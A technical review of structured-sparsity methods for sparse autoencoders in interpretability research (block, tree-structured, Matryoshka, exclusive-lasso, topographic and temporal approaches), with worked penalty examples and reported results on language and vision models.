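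| Compared with | ReLU autoencoder | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka |

No experiment has changed the Group SAE into SASA one step at a time, so most explanations for their different results are inferences. The selection rule alone probably does not explain the difference, because the Group SAE also did badly with TopK.

Signed values are a more plausible cause, since they allow one block to cover a whole plane. Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic data give this some indirect support. SASA with blocks of 16 used an average of 1.0 blocks for features of up to 12 dimensions and 1.2 for features of 16 dimensions. It kept features together without the nuclear norm penalty, which was switched off for this test. But their activations contained four of 256 features in 768 dimensions, a much easier problem than 16 of 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions.

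Dalili and Mahdavi did test the effect of block size on GPT-2, holding the number of active latents at 120. Mean absorption was:

| | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary autoencoder | 21.7% | 46.4% |
| SASA, blocks of two | 13.9% | 43.4% |
| SASA, blocks of six | 11.3% | 23.9% |

For first letters, SASA with blocks of two already achieved about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore came either from grouping latents in pairs or from something unrelated to groups, such as signed values or input normalisation. A version with blocks of one would distinguish the two, but Dalili and Mahdavi do not report one. For concept families, nearly all the improvement came from the larger blocks, though larger blocks are also larger units in that test.

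Block size made less difference when the classifier could use up to 24 atoms. With a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, it identified family members with 92.4 percent accuracy for blocks of two, 95.7 percent for blocks of four or six, and 91.4 percent for blocks of eight. The best ordinary autoencoder reached 84.5 percent. So SASA's advantage in this test did not depend on blocks large enough to hold a complicated feature.

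The measures also differ. Engels judged the Group SAE mainly by whether a few groups could represent a known circle, and SASA does not clearly pass that test in Mistral. Engels did not measure absorption, so the Group SAE might have reduced it too.

### Regions instead of sums

Two other methods use multi-dimensional units without starting from block sparsity. Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 to search for manifolds in language models. Like ReLU, it removes negative values, which may be one reason it did worse than block-sparse featurizers on the synthetic manifolds of Fel and colleagues. When Fel and colleagues allowed signed values and selected whole blocks by norm, SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85. They report the two changes only together, so the result does not isolate the effect of allowing signed values.

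The other method, the mixture of factor analysers, departs further from the sparse autoencoder. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used it to divide activation space into regions. In this model, each activation comes from one region *k*:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary around it, $z_k$ holds the coordinates along those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. As in a block, the subspace spanned by the columns matters more than any single column.

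Since nobody knows which region produced an activation, the method computes the probability $R_k(x)$ of each one. It then reconstructs the activation as an average, weighted by these probabilities:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k R_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k)$$

The probabilities add up to 1, which is the crucial difference from an autoencoder. Suppose one region describes a feature along the horizontal axis and another describes one along the vertical axis, both centred at zero. If both features have a value of 1, the activation is (1, 1). The regions' reconstructions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any weighted average of them lies on the line between these points. Equal weights give (0.5, 0.5). A block-sparse autoencoder adds the two contributions and obtains (1, 1).

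A mixture could use a separate region for each combination of features, but there may be too many combinations. Fel and colleagues' synthetic data allow more than 10 million. When they kept the mixture's subspaces but added the contributions instead of averaging them, its score on these data rose from 0.38 to 0.88. They regard this change as a heuristic because the altered method no longer follows from a consistent statistical model.

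### What the mixture found

Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 mixtures to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 100 million activations for each mixture. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each region. The regions fell roughly into two kinds. Narrow regions covered a particular token, such as "National", and their directions separated its uses in different contexts. Broad regions covered a theme such as films, with directions that separated genres.

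With more regions, a larger share of them became narrow, especially in Gemma, though most of Llama's stayed broad even at the largest size. In both networks, neighbouring regions had related meanings and a broad subject such as emotions spanned several of them, so the mixture also divides concepts among its units.

The method nonetheless performed well in practical tests. Shafran and colleagues compared it with supervised methods for finding the part of an activation that carries a given piece of information. It beat one strong method on five of eight tasks and was often competitive with the best method. They also steered the networks by moving an activation partway towards a region's centre. In most settings this worked better than steering with SAE latents, typically doubling a score for coherence and agreement with the intended concept.

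The steering result supports using regions more than it supports multi-dimensional features, because it steers towards a region's centre, which is a single point, and does not use the ten directions around it. The good results are also consistent with the poor synthetic score. Each position in a text holds only one token, so token identity suits a model that chooses one region. But a passage's topic, grammar and tone are all present at once, so a sum describes them more naturally.

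### Do blocks suit language?

Fel and colleagues suspect that plain block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language, just as they think single directions are wrong for the manifolds in vision models. They expect other kinds of data to need units that reflect hierarchy, time, overlap or composition. This is a conjecture, because they tested their featurizers only on vision and image-generation models. SASA's results are the closest thing to evidence against it.

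Some of SASA's blocks illustrate why the question is hard to settle. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. Another separates the names of sports, championships and awards. The first block could represent a single feature for time, or several features that share a block because their words often occur in the same passages or because one broad category contains them all. Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for days, months and years in the same layer, and six dimensions have room for three circles in separate planes.

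Another option is to train an ordinary autoencoder and look for structure among its latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents promotes or suppresses the other's activity. Besides concepts they already knew about, they found a manifold for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The groups need not be chosen before training, but this method can find only structure that the autoencoder has preserved. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block-sparse featurizers, considers such searches a clear success but doubts that they are the most efficient approach, and is working on architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

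## Can a sparsity constraint express hierarchy?

A norm with nested groups can allow a specific latent to be active only when its general parent is, but the researcher has to know the hierarchy in advance. Nobody knows it in advance for a sparse autoencoder, so recent designs either encourage general and specific latents to separate without linking them, or learn the links during training.

### A group for every branch

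Suppose that each latent has a place in a tree, with "dog" above "corgi" and "greyhound". We want a latent to be nonzero only if all its ancestors are nonzero. Equivalently, if a latent is zero, all its descendants must be zero too. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, pursue this with a norm that Zhao and colleagues had introduced a year earlier:

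$$\Omega(z) = \sum_{j} w_j \|z_{D(j)}\|_2$$

Here $D(j)$ is the group containing latent *j* and all its descendants, and $w_j$ is a positive weight. Like the group lasso, the norm tends to set whole groups to zero, and each group is a complete branch of the tree.

With one parent, one child and weights of 1, the norm is

$$\Omega(z) = |z_c| + \sqrt{z_p^2 + z_c^2}$$

The child appears in both terms and the parent in only one. If the child is already large, activating the parent adds little to the penalty.

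### Thresholding from the leaves to the root

Because the groups overlap, we can't threshold each one independently. Jenatton and colleagues prove that a single pass still gives the exact solution for perpendicular atoms, as long as we threshold each group after all the groups inside it. For a parent of 0.3, a child of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, there are two steps:

1. The child's own group comes first, and soft-thresholding reduces 0.4 to 0.2.
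2. The pair is now (0.3, 0.2), with a norm of 0.36. The block soft-threshold multiplies both values by 1 − 0.2/0.36, or about 0.45, which leaves about 0.13 and 0.09.

Starting with the pair would instead give (0.18, 0.04), a slightly worse solution. The pass also takes little compute, since its number of operations grows linearly with the number of latents, as it does for L1.

| Parent and child before | Separate thresholds (L1) | Tree-structured norm |
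|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.10, 0.20) | (0.13, 0.09) |
| (0.3, 0.15) | (0.10, 0) | (0.10, 0) |
| (0.05, 0.3) | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0) |
| (0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.20) | (0.01, 0.02) |

In the last two rows, L1 keeps a child without its parent. The tree norm removes both latents in one case and keeps both in the other, so it satisfies the rule each time. But a parent of 0.01 is active only in the sense that it is nonzero. The norm constrains which latents are nonzero and doesn't require the parent to be large enough to be meaningful.

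The rule can also fail if the parent is exactly zero before thresholding, which often happens after a ReLU. For example, the values (0, 0.5) become (0, 0.1), so the child is active without its parent.

Jenatton and colleagues also used the norm to learn dictionaries. They fixed the shape of the tree, and training determined each atom's position in it. This improved the reconstruction of image patches and produced hierarchies of topics from text documents.

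The same approach extends to groups that overlap without forming a tree. The zeros of the code are then generally a union of groups, and the remaining latents form the support. For example, suppose there are four latents in a row, and the groups are all the runs that include the first or last latent, except the whole row. Setting any of these groups to zero removes latents only from the ends, so the support is always an unbroken run. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) notes that thresholding is harder without a tree, but still efficient if the penalty uses each group's largest absolute value instead of its L2 norm.

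### Does the tree norm discourage absorption?

In the earlier example of absorption, the latent for "short" took over a share δ of the direction for "starts with S", and L1 fell steadily as δ rose. Now suppose that "short" is a child of "starts with S" in the tree. The penalties for the token "short" are:

| Share absorbed, δ | L1 | Tree-structured norm | Number of active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
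| 0 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2 |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 |

The tree norm penalizes full absorption more than no absorption, but its penalty is lowest at about 31 percent absorption. The version that counts active groups penalizes full absorption and no absorption equally, because an active child keeps the parent's group active even when the parent is off.

The norm only helps if the right latents are already parent and child. If the latent for "short" is in a different branch from the latent for "starts with S", it can still absorb that feature. The autoencoders described next are designed for the same goal but don't use this norm.

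### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires several nested prefixes of the code to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train it on the loss

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents and *M* is the list of prefix lengths. They add the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they need to be useful for many inputs, while later ones can specialise.

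This discourages absorption. Suppose the first prefix contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". The full code reconstructs "short" exactly for any δ. The prefix reconstructs only (1 − δ) of the general direction and misses the rest of the token, so its squared error is 1 + δ², which is lowest when δ is 0. A limit on active latents still favors absorption, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

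Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the shortest of which had 2,048 latents. With 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka latents also isolated concepts better. Removing the latents for one class reduced the accuracy of classifiers for other classes less than it did with other designs. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for BatchTopK.

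The design reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took about 50 percent longer to train. On models trained only to play chess or Othello, it had no clear advantage and did slightly worse than other designs when many latents were active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested loss does not guarantee the same features in different training runs.

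The reduction in absorption may not hold everywhere. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, the Matryoshka design showed more first-letter absorption than TopK.

Variations on the loss support the prefix explanation. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the short prefixes less weight, the language model's predictions from the reconstructions improved but absorption increased. Using ten prefixes instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made predictions worse and lowered interpretability.

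A short prefix can also distort the general latents, because they have to compensate for the specific latents it lacks. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses a toy model to study how to balance the losses, with one parent feature and three child features that can fire only when the parent does. The first prefix has a single latent. If each child fires independently on 15 percent of the inputs that contain the parent, the atom that minimises this prefix's error lies about 16 degrees from the parent's true direction, tilted towards the children.

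A parent atom tilted toward its children adds a little of every child to the reconstruction, so each child's atom has to subtract its siblings' contributions. This may explain a result in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025). On synthetic data, a Matryoshka autoencoder avoided absorption, but its sibling atoms pointed partly away from each other, unlike the true directions.

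### Choosing atoms one at a time

Costa and colleagues' own design, MP-SAE, changes the encoder instead of the loss. It uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm for sparse coding:

1. It computes the dot product of every atom with the part of the activation that remains unexplained.
2. It selects the atom with the largest dot product and uses that number as the latent's value.
3. It subtracts the atom's contribution and repeats the process on what is left.

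*SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes this as a TopK autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time instead of all at once. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, though not necessarily to earlier ones. Costa and colleagues wanted this property because earlier work on language models had found that parent and child concepts tend to have perpendicular directions.

The synthetic test of MP-SAE had 11 parent features, three of which had three children each, for a total of 20 features. When siblings were not too similar, MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into their children. On activations from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE also explained more variance than the other designs at the same number of active latents.

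However, nothing in the algorithm makes it choose the parent first. Suppose the dictionary contains an atom for "starts with S" and a merged atom for "short". The activation for "short" has a dot product of 1 with the "starts with S" atom and 1.41 with the merged one. MP-SAE picks the merged atom, which leaves no residual, so the "starts with S" latent does not fire. Merging also saves a step, so training favors absorption about as much as it does under TopK.

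This fits the results on GPT-2 small, where *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) found that MP-SAE had the best reconstruction of four designs but worse absorption and splitting than TopK. Costa and colleagues say they intended MP-SAE's assumptions to suit a particular kind of structure, and did not intend it to be a superior design.

### Does EWG-SAE link parents to children?

The Exponentially-Weighted Group SAE, or EWG-SAE, divides the latents into five groups and penalises each group half as heavily as the one before. Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, give the weights as

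$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{base} \times 0.5^k$$

The lightest weight is therefore a sixteenth of the heaviest. The weights alone do not make latents depend on each other. If they multiply an L1 norm, the penalty is separable across latents. If they multiply the L2 norm of each group, the penalty couples latents within a group, but it does not couple a parent in one group to its child in another.

A separable penalty can nonetheless discourage absorption if it weights general latents lightly enough. Suppose "starts with S" has a quarter of the weight of "short". The weighted L1 penalty on the token "short" is then 1.25 without absorption and 1.41 with full absorption. With half the weight, full absorption still gives the lower penalty, at 1.41 compared with 1.5. Partial absorption lowers the penalty in both cases. The method therefore depends on training to put general features in lightly penalised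 groups.

Li and Ren report less absorption and take negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. These correlations are weak evidence, because a parent that fires whenever its child does should correlate positively with it.

### Autoencoders with explicit parents

Three designs from 2025 and 2026 record which latent is the parent of which. The simplest, from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), gives every latent of a TopK autoencoder its own small autoencoder. This inner autoencoder runs only when its parent is active, works in a low-dimensional subspace and keeps one latent active. For example, a "dog" latent could supply the general direction while its inner autoencoder adds what distinguishes a corgi.

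On layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, a hierarchical sparse autoencoder reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. One of its latents responded to marriage in general, with inner latents for divorce and engagement. The architecture ensures that an inner latent fires only when its parent does, but not that its meaning falls under the parent's.

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead train four complete autoencoders with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and link each latent to at most one parent in the next smaller autoencoder. An extra loss pushes the parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's:

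$$\|f_p(x) - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\|_2^2$$

Training also randomly swaps the contributions of parents and their children during reconstruction. Every 5,000 steps, it links each latent to the most similar candidate parent, but leaves the worst-matching 20 percent without one. In this design, children replace their parent with a finer description instead of adding detail to it. Luo and colleagues therefore treat feature splitting as evidence of hierarchy and use it. They report more coherent links than those found by comparing separately trained autoencoders, with similar reconstruction quality.

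### How Tree SAE works

Tree SAE has the most informative tests of the three, because Cao and colleagues compared it directly with Matryoshka and MP-SAE and checked whether its pairs had related meanings. It divides one dictionary into two or four layers. A latent can have one parent in any lower layer, or none. If latent *i* has parent *p*, its value is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

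The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with the layers as prefixes, so the main additions to Matryoshka training are the gate and the learned links.

A child with an unsuitable parent may never fire, and gradients cannot change which parent it has. Training therefore regularly reassigns children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. For each possible parent, it adds up the reconstruction loss on the inputs where that parent fires, and it gives more children to parents with higher totals. If two parents have totals of 12 and 5 and there are four children to distribute, the first gets three and the second gets one. This split makes the smallest share of loss per child as large as possible, at 4.

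### Are the pairs really parents and children?

Researchers often identify a parent latent by checking that it is active whenever the child is. Cao and colleagues show that unrelated latents can also pass this test. One latent, active mainly on words about time such as "today" and "morning", also had low values on political words such as "Republican", so it was active whenever a latent for politics was. Latents that fire on a large share of all tokens also pass the test by chance with many unrelated latents.

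Their additional test trains a linear classifier to detect when the child is active. If $v_c$ is the direction it learns, and $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the atoms of the parent and child, the pair's score is

$$S(p, c) = \min(v_c \cdot d_c,\ v_c \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both atoms point partly in the direction of the child's concept. The politics latent fails because the time latent's atom points very little in the politics direction. The test also guards against the tree norm's weakness, where a parent with a negligible value satisfies the rule.

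For the main comparison, Cao and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 possible parents from each autoencoder and counted a pair as hierarchical if both atoms were among the five that best matched the child's direction. Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or MP-SAE, whether the pairs came from its own links or from a search by coverage. Its own links were slightly more reliable. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time.

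Tree SAE reduced absorption and splitting about as much as Matryoshka did, which suggests that the nested loss accounts for most of that improvement and the gate adds little. It reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK, but it had many more dead latents than the other designs, and some of its links still joined unrelated concepts. Its advantage in hierarchical pairs was measured in one small language model, using a metric that Cao and colleagues devised alongside the autoencoder.

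### When a feature has two parents

The word "Spain" starts with S and names a country, so a latent for it should have two parents. The methods handle this differently:

| Method | Where the hierarchy comes from | A feature with two parents |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-structured norm | Imposed on a known tree | Does not fit in a tree |
| Matryoshka, MP-SAE, EWG-SAE | Encouraged, without links | Causes no conflict |
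| Muchane and colleagues | Imposed by the architecture, with meanings learned | Needs a copy under each parent |
| Luo and colleagues | Learned links, encouraged by the loss | Keeps the most similar parent |
| Tree SAE | Learned links, imposed by a gate | Keeps one parent |

Keeping only one parent limits the protection against absorption. If Tree SAE places "Spain" under "country", the gate prevents "Spain" from firing when "country" is off, but it doesn't stop "Spain" from absorbing the direction for "starts with S".

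Overlapping groups can represent a feature with two parents. If "Spain" belongs to the group of "country" and to the group of "starts with S", setting either group to zero also sets "Spain" to zero, so it can be active only when both parents are. These groups overlap without one containing the other, so a single pass from leaves to root no longer guarantees the exact solution.

Penalties whose possible zero sets are unions of groups can't express the rule that a child needs at least one of its parents. Suppose a vision model's "handle" latent should be active only with "door" or "cup". The penalty must then allow "cup" alone to be zero, and also "door" alone. But any union of possible zero sets is also possible, so both parents can be zero while "handle" is active. Expressing this rule requires a penalty whose possible supports, the sets of active latents, are unions of groups.

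Latents with multiple parents appear to be common in practice. When Bussmann and colleagues linked latents across autoencoders of increasing size, specific latents often matched several general ones, and the researchers kept only the closest match to draw a tree. But they linked latents by similar activity, so some of the extra parents may be spurious, like the link Cao and colleagues found between time and politics.

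## How are exclusion, neighbourhood, time and shared use expressed?

Besides grouping latents into blocks or tree branches, penalties can make latents compete, make nearby units respond similarly, keep part of a code steady from one token to the next, or encourage the same latent to be used for both images and text. Several of these penalties apply the norms of the group lasso in a different order or to different groups, such as the values of one latent on several inputs.

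### Latents that compete

The exclusive lasso swaps the norms of the group lasso. It uses L1 inside each group and adds up the squares of the results:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\|z_g\|_1^2$$

For a group of two latents, the square is

$$(|z_1| + |z_2|)^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 2|z_1 z_2|$$

The last term adds to the penalty only when both latents are active. Without the factor of ½, and with groups {1,2} and {3,4}, the penalty totals 16 for the earlier codes A and 8 for codes B, whereas the group lasso penalty was lower for A.

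*Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso* (Campbell and Allen, 2015) traces the penalty to a 2010 paper by Zhou and colleagues and develops it for regression. The aim is to select at least one variable from every group. For example, an investor might try to imitate a stock index with only 50 stocks, but include some from every sector of the economy.

With perpendicular atoms and nonnegative values, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each member of a group. This amount is λ times the sum of the values that remain, so a strong latent raises the threshold for the others in its group. The next table compares this rule, for λ = 1, with two rules that use a fixed threshold of 0.5:

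| Group before | Exclusive lasso | Separate soft-thresholds (L1) | Block soft-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0.28) |
| (1, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.61, 0.49) |
| (0.1, 0.05) | (0.05, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the exclusive lasso leaves both latents active, and Campbell and Allen acknowledge that it does not guarantee a single winner. In the third row, the penalty keeps a member of a very weak group. This suits the investor, who wants every sector represented, but most groups in a sparse code should be inactive on any given input. An autoencoder would therefore need another rule, such as TopK, to switch whole groups off.

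Exclusion also works against the purpose of a block. If two latents represent a point halfway between their atoms on a circle, their values are (0.707, 0.707) and the penalty, without the factor of ½, is 2. A single latent with an atom in that direction would have a penalty of only 1. The exclusive lasso therefore encourages an autoencoder to cover the circle with many atoms, each with its own latent. It suits features that are alternatives, such as breeds of dog, better than the coordinates of one feature.

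### Regions that compete for a latent

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) apply exclusion to regions of an image instead of groups of latents. They found that SAE latents in vision-language models, which process images and text together, often fire on scattered, unrelated patches. One latent fired on both a park bench and the grass. Their autoencoder, S²AE, makes the regions of an image compete for each latent.

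Nobody labels the regions. S²AE finds them from the network's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other:

1. It averages the attention between each pair of patches over all layers and both directions, and converts high attention into a small distance.
2. It multiplies this by the distance between the patches in the image, raised to the power 0.02. Position therefore has only a slight influence, since patches ten times further apart have their distance raised by less than 5 percent.
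3. It repeatedly merges the closest patches until 20 regions remain.

The penalties depend on whether a latent is active at each patch, regardless of its value. Let $s_{jg}$ be the square root of the number of patches in region *g* where latent *j* is active, which is the L2 norm of its on-off values. For *m* latents and *G* regions, the two penalties are

$$L_{excl} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\left(\sum_{g} s_{jg}\right)^2, \qquad L_{group} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} s_{jg}$$

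Suppose a latent fires on four patches. Leaving out the averaging, its penalties are:

| Location of the four patches | Exclusion | Group |
|---|---|---|
| All in one region | 4 | 2 |
| Two in each of two regions | 8 | 2.83 |
| In four different regions | 16 | 4 |

Both penalties favour keeping the latent in one region. Only the group penalty grows by less with each additional patch in that region, which encourages the latent to cover the whole region.

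Liao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 114,688 latents and K = 256 on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored each latent by the intersection over union (shared patches divided by patches in either) of its active area and the best-matching region. At layer 15, the average score rose from 0.516 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.594 for S²AE. S²AE still explained over 99 percent of the variance and used about 180 to 215 latents per input instead of 256.

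However, the regions in this test came from the same procedure as those in training. The score therefore measures how well training met its own objective, and the regions may not match real objects. Liao and colleagues also tested each penalty separately. Besides the overlap score, they measured how similar the sets of active latents were for patches in the same region:

| Penalties | Overlap with a region | Similarity within a region |
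|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusion | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusion penalty produced all of the improvement in overlap, but it also made patches in the same region less similar. The group penalty restored some of this similarity, but with both penalties it was still lower than in the ordinary autoencoder.

The claim in the paper's title, that concepts become consistent across modalities, also needs qualification. A language model wrote separate descriptions of each latent from the images and the text that activated it, and judged whether they agreed. At layer 15, the share of latents whose descriptions agreed, among those with both, rose from 32.2 to 34.8 percent. But the share of latents with both descriptions fell from 68.1 to 40.4 percent. Multiplying these shows that the share of all describable latents with consistent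 meanings in both modalities fell from about 22 to 14 percent. This share also fell at layers 10 and 20, but rose slightly at layer 5.

### Units on a map

A block has a sharp boundary, so two latents either belong together or do not. In 2001 Aapo Hyvärinen, Patrik Hoyer and Mika Inki removed the boundaries from independent subspace analysis. Their method, topographic independent component analysis, arranges the units on a grid and gives each unit a group made up of itself and its neighbours. A penalty of this kind is

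$$\sum_{i}\sqrt{\sum_{j \in N(i)} z_j^2}$$

where $N(i)$ is the neighbourhood of unit *i*. Suppose four latents form a ring and each neighbourhood contains a latent and the next one along. If latents 1 and 2 have the value 1 and the others are zero, the penalty is √2 + 1 + 0 + 1, or 3.41. If latents 1 and 3 are active instead, it is 4. The penalty therefore favours codes whose active latents are close together. Every latent has neighbours on both sides, so related features can spread over the map without having to fit into a block of fixed size.

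More recent work applies the idea to a network's own neurons while it learns its task. One motive is interpretability. *Topoformer* (2025) points out that the spatial organisation of the brain's cells makes it easier to interpret, in one respect, than an artificial network. The Topoformer is a language model that arranges parts of its attention layers on grids and connects only nearby units. The paper reports that topographic organisation developed in each layer without significantly reducing performance.

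Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, keep all the connections and add a spatial loss instead. For each layer, they compute the correlation between the activations of every pair of units, $r$, and the inverse of the distance between them, $d$. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, d)\right)$$

The loss is 0 if the correlation between units rises in perfect proportion to their closeness, and 1 if the relation is exactly reversed. To save computation, it is calculated in five random neighbourhoods per layer. The positions of the units are shuffled differently in each layer, because otherwise the network can lower the loss by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

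TopoLM has a similar design to GPT-2 small, with the 784 units of each layer arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. Its loss on unseen text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for an identical model without the spatial loss. This corresponds to a rise in perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, from about 19.4 to 21.7. TopoLM also scored slightly lower on BLiMP, a grammar test, but about the same on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks.

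The units formed visible clusters, including some that respond more strongly to verbs and others that respond more strongly to nouns. The clustering was moderate for individual units and strong after Rathi and colleagues blurred the map to imitate a brain scan. Blurring makes any map smoother, so the result for individual units is more relevant to interpretability.

TopoLoss, from Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, applies to weights instead of activations. It places the units of a layer on a sheet, with each unit's incoming weights stacked at its position. Each layer $C_i$ of this stack is a map of one incoming weight across the sheet, and $C_i'$ is a blurred copy of it. The loss is the negative of their average cosine similarity:

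$$L_{topo} = -\operatorname{mean}_i\ \cos(C_i,\, C_i')$$

The cosine similarity of two maps is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Blurring a map changes it little if its neighbouring values are already alike. The loss therefore gives nearby units similar incoming weights, which makes them respond to similar inputs.

How much the topographic loss reduces performance depends on its strength. When Deb and colleagues applied it to the same parts of an image classifier as an earlier topographic method, accuracy fell by 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for the earlier method. At the strongest setting they tried, accuracy fell by 25 percent. Small language models trained with the loss scored close to their ordinary counterparts on BLiMP. The topographic networks also lost less performance when small weights were removed. In one language model, shrinking the topographic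 layers cut total parameters by 19 percent while largely preserving performance, especially when the topographic loss was strong.

In the image classifier, units that prefer faces lay near those that prefer bodies and apart from those that prefer scenes, as in the visual cortex. This map makes units of a given kind easier to find, but it does not necessarily make a single unit easier to understand, since a unit that responds to both cats and cars could have neighbours that do the same. Neither spatial loss rewards zeros, so these networks are ordered but not necessarily sparse. Deb and colleagues found that more topographic networks had activations of lower effective dimensionality, so part of the order may come from neighbours duplicating each other's information.

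### Codes that persist over time

An ordinary sparse autoencoder ignores token order. Its loss adds up the errors and penalties of individual activations, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data would not change the total. *Priors in Time* interprets this as an assumption that concepts occur independently over time and that their statistics stay the same throughout a text. But it finds that in language models, the number of dimensions that concepts use grows as a text goes on, and correlations between concepts depend on the context.

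*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the topic of a passage usually lasts for many tokens, while grammatical properties change from word to word. In the sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy," a latent for plant biology should stay active throughout, while one for plural nouns should fire only on "plants".

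Their autoencoder reserves the first 20 percent of its latents for such lasting, high-level features. These latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder with two prefixes, and the rest supply what is missing. A contrastive loss then makes the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens similar. For *N* pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts, let $h_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level code of the later token in pair *i*, and let *s* be the cosine similarity of two codes. The main term is

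$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s(h_t^{(i)},\, h_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j}\exp s(h_t^{(i)},\, h_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

A second term makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

The denominator prevents a trivial solution in which the high-level code never changes. For two pairs from different texts, the term is 0.31 if the codes are identical within each pair and perpendicular between pairs. It rises to 0.69 if all four codes are identical, the same value as when all four are perpendicular to one another. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a high-level code can become stronger or weaker between tokens without raising the loss, provided its latents keep the same proportions.

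Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active ones on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. They then trained classifiers on the codes of exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, the subject of its question and which question it came from. Classifiers using the temporal autoencoder's codes were clearly better at predicting the subject and the question than those using codes from BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, and about as good at predicting part of speech. When the researchers joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the temporal autoencoder's most active latents changed at the boundaries, while those of a Matryoshka autoencoder changed at almost every token.

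Identifying the question is close to what the contrastive loss trains for, because neighbouring tokens nearly always come from the same question. Predicting the subject is better evidence, since it requires similar codes for different questions that were never paired in training. But a persistent feature need not concern meaning, since a text's language and formatting style also persist. Meaning can also depend on a single token, such as "not". The method leaves 80 percent of the latents free to represent such brief features.

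The method proposed in *Priors in Time*, called Temporal Feature Analysis, relates a token to its context without requiring neighbouring codes to match. It divides an activation into two parts:

$$x_t \approx x_t^{pred} + x_t^{new}$$

Temporal Feature Analysis splits an activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that contains whatever is new. In a text that counts "one, two, three", the number changes at each step, but the change is predictable from context. A loss that rewards similar codes would treat this change as a difference to reduce, while Temporal Feature Analysis could assign it to the predictable part.

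### One latent for images and text

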